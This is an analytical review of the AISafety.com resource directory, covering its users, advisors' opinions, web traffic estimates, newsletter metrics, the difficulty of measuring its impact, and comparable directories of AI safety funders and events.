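Manifund's referral is more independent. The forum version of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Carol N posted in July 2026, points readers to AISafety.com for another database of funders and for the funding newsletter.

People who advise newcomers don't always recommend the site. The EA Forum's post index, *AI safety resources and materials*, lists a question from 7 September 2026 in which a user called Rasool asked where people point newcomers who want to get involved. None of the four comments on it recommends AISafety.com.

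The commenters doubted that a page of links could work. One had helped write such a page for AI Safety Quest, which offers guidance calls. In their experience, a general page is too vague to help anyone, while a specific one gets very long or needs a lot of filtering by seniority, past career, location and family situation. They settled on a short list of introductory resources that were unlikely to change. Another commenter thought there were already far too many links, and that coaching programs exist largely to pick out the relevant ones. A third, who had coached people, sent most of them the same links but found it helped to explain why a resource suited each person.

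This is a fair objection to any large directory. The filters and recommended options on AISafety.com partly address it, but they cannot account for someone's family or finances. The advisors page can help with this by directing people to someone who will ask about their circumstances. Four comments are too few to show how well known the site is among people who give advice.

### Organizers, a donor and a critic

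Organizers of events and programs get free publicity from the site, but some need it much more than others. BlueDot Impact, for example, was involved in five of the 21 events in the newsletters from 21 May to 12 June 2026, but its own website has far more visitors than AISafety.com, so a listing probably adds little to its reach. The Beijing AI Safety Residency was a three-month stay at a new hub for researchers who wanted to work alongside Chinese colleagues, and *AI Safety Events & Training* linked directly to its application form. A new program like that could easily get a good share of its applicants from one newsletter. There are no known figures from any organizer on how many applicants a listing brings.

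One person has credited the site with a concrete result. Tenoke, a reader of *Map of AI Safety v2*, wrote that the donation guide had led them to make a small donation to AI safety, but did not give the amount or the recipient. They were less sure about the map, which they thought looked cool "at minimum".

In the same thread, someone mentioned that AI Panic, a newsletter critical of the field, had used the map the day before in a post called "The Doomer's Dilemma". Robertson replied that the author "appears to be quite a fan of the map". Neither of them described the post's argument, so the thread doesn't show how the critic interpreted the map. The map probably appeals to critics because it puts the field's research groups, advocates, funders and media in one picture.

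### What the team learned from its users

The regular users who knew only one or two of the ten pages often found the others useful when the team showed them.

The team did not publish how many people it spoke to, how it found them or what it asked. It probably held interviews or live sessions, since it showed people the pages and noted their reactions.

It is easy to believe that regular users knew few of the pages, even if the sample was small, because they had no reason to pretend. Their liking for the other pages is weaker evidence, because people tend to be polite when someone shows them something they have made, and it is easier to call a page useful than to come back to it. The finding also covers only regular users, so it does not explain why other people visited once and never returned. If it holds more widely, many regular users were using AISafety.com as one or two good lists and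 were mostly unaware of the central hub the team had in mind.

### Visitors and subscribers

There are no known visitor numbers from the team itself. Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates web traffic, put AISafety.com at 38,800 visits in October 2025, or about 1,250 a day. Its estimates for several other sites in the field give a sense of scale:

| Website | Visits, October 2025 | Pages per visit | Average visit (min:sec) |
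|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LessWrong | 1,800,000 | 3.21 | 4:30 |
| Alignment Forum | 279,500 | 1.87 | 1:48 |
| BlueDot Impact | 161,300 | 3.62 | 2:17 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 70,000 | 2.33 | 0:41 |
| AISafety.com | 38,800 | 1.95 | 1:34 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 31,600 | 2.30 | 1:06 |

Similarweb counts visits, so someone who comes back every week is counted each time. About half of the visits to AISafety.com ended after a single page. A directory is meant to send people elsewhere, such as to a course or a local group, and Similarweb's figures cannot separate visitors who found the right link within a minute from those who gave up.

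October 2025 was also the last full month before the redesign, which the team hoped would lead people to more of the pages. For January 2026, Similarweb (2026) estimated 2.01 pages per visit, hardly more than in October, and an average visit 22 seconds longer. Two months are a poor basis for comparison, especially for a small site whose traffic seems to vary widely. AISafety.com's worldwide rank was about 850,000 in both October and January, yet Similarweb shows an apparent change of more than 318,000 places between December and January.

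The number of newsletter subscribers is not public either. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, counted 118 issues of *AI Safety Events & Training* by June 2026 but shows the subscriber count only to paying customers. That count would miss anyone who doesn't subscribe but follows the separate feeds for events and training programs, which Robertson created in autumn 2026 at a reader's request.

Forum votes are a rough measure of interest in the team's announcements. On the EA Forum, the new map got 59 points in April 2025, the redesign 22 that November, the funding newsletter 19 in January 2026 and the new events and training pages 8 in August. The decline does not necessarily mean that fewer people were using the site. A new map is more exciting than a better table of events, and people who already use a page have little reason to vote for an announcement about it.

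### From visits to results

None of these figures measures how many people joined a course, won a grant or found a job because of AISafety.com, and neither do the known grant records. Longterm Wiki's *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure* records a $99,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to AED in October 2023 and gives its purpose but no results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's later grant was for general support. If October 2025 was a typical month, the site gets about 466,000 visits a year on a budget of about $100,000, or 21 cents a visit, but whether that is good value depends on what visitors do next.

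A directory's effect is hard to measure because the site usually loses track of people as soon as they click on a link. A training program, by contrast, knows who took part and can ask them a year later what they are doing. The Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness estimates for student and professional programs in 2023, but the EA Forum's index of resources has no equivalent for a directory. Referrals make the effect harder to trace, because a student who hears about a course from an advisor will remember the advisor, even if the advisor found the course on AISafety.com.

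The team could count clicks on outgoing links, or ask organizers to add AISafety.com to the "How did you hear about us?" question on their application forms. That would give a better idea of how many people find programs through the site, but not how many would have found them anyway. Someone motivated enough to look through a list of fellowships might well have heard of MATS from a friend or a forum a week later.

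People who find a program through the site may take places that would otherwise have gone to others. If a bootcamp has 20 places and 200 applicants, and a listing brings in ten more applicants, the bootcamp still trains 20 people. The listing helps only to the extent that some of the ten are better suited than the people they displace. The same applies to a fund with a fixed budget. But a student group that takes anyone gains a member whenever a visitor joins, and a self-study course has no limit on places. The site may well do more good per visitor through its little-known groups and free courses than through the competitive fellowships that newcomers most want to find. There is no public data to check this.

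### Other directories

AISafety.com was meant to save people from searching many separate lists, but new ones keep appearing. Two by the same person appeared in the EA Forum index in 2026, a careers navigator in March and "a very long list" of hiring resources in May. Some of these lists are better than AISafety.com for particular tasks.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers far fewer funders than AISafety.com but in much more detail. Its summary table of 1 November lists 13, compared with 61 entries in the March preview of AISafety.com's funding page. Manifund sorts the 13 roughly by the money they move each year and estimates their staff and their giving in 2025 and 2026, but warns that many numbers are best guesses. Six take general applications. The five that expect to give the most in 2026 do not, though the largest, Coefficient Giving, has open calls for certain kinds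 of work. For someone planning to live on grants, these details are more informative than a count of open funders.

The bulletin also has some of the information on approval rates that one reader requested from AISafety.com. For instance, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. AISafety.com is still the better place to look for small or unusual funders.

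AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists conferences, workshops, fellowships, social gatherings and calls for papers, and is updated weekly. It ranks them by a "salience" score and shows the signals behind each score. The Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford in May 2026 scored 1.00. The AISafety.com team evidently thought highly of the conference too, since one preview of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, features it, though without a stated reason. Readers can dispute a visible score more easily than an unexplained choice, although a formula can be as wrong as an editor.

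Linda Linsefors's *Lots of Links* covers a range closer to AISafety.com's, from communities to news. She intends it as a reference for looking up something specific, and advises newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact AI Safety Quest or read only the highlighted links. She describes its upkeep as sporadic and asks for help with it, and the last update listed is 13 December 2024. AISafety.com, by contrast, has paid staff and a schedule of checks.
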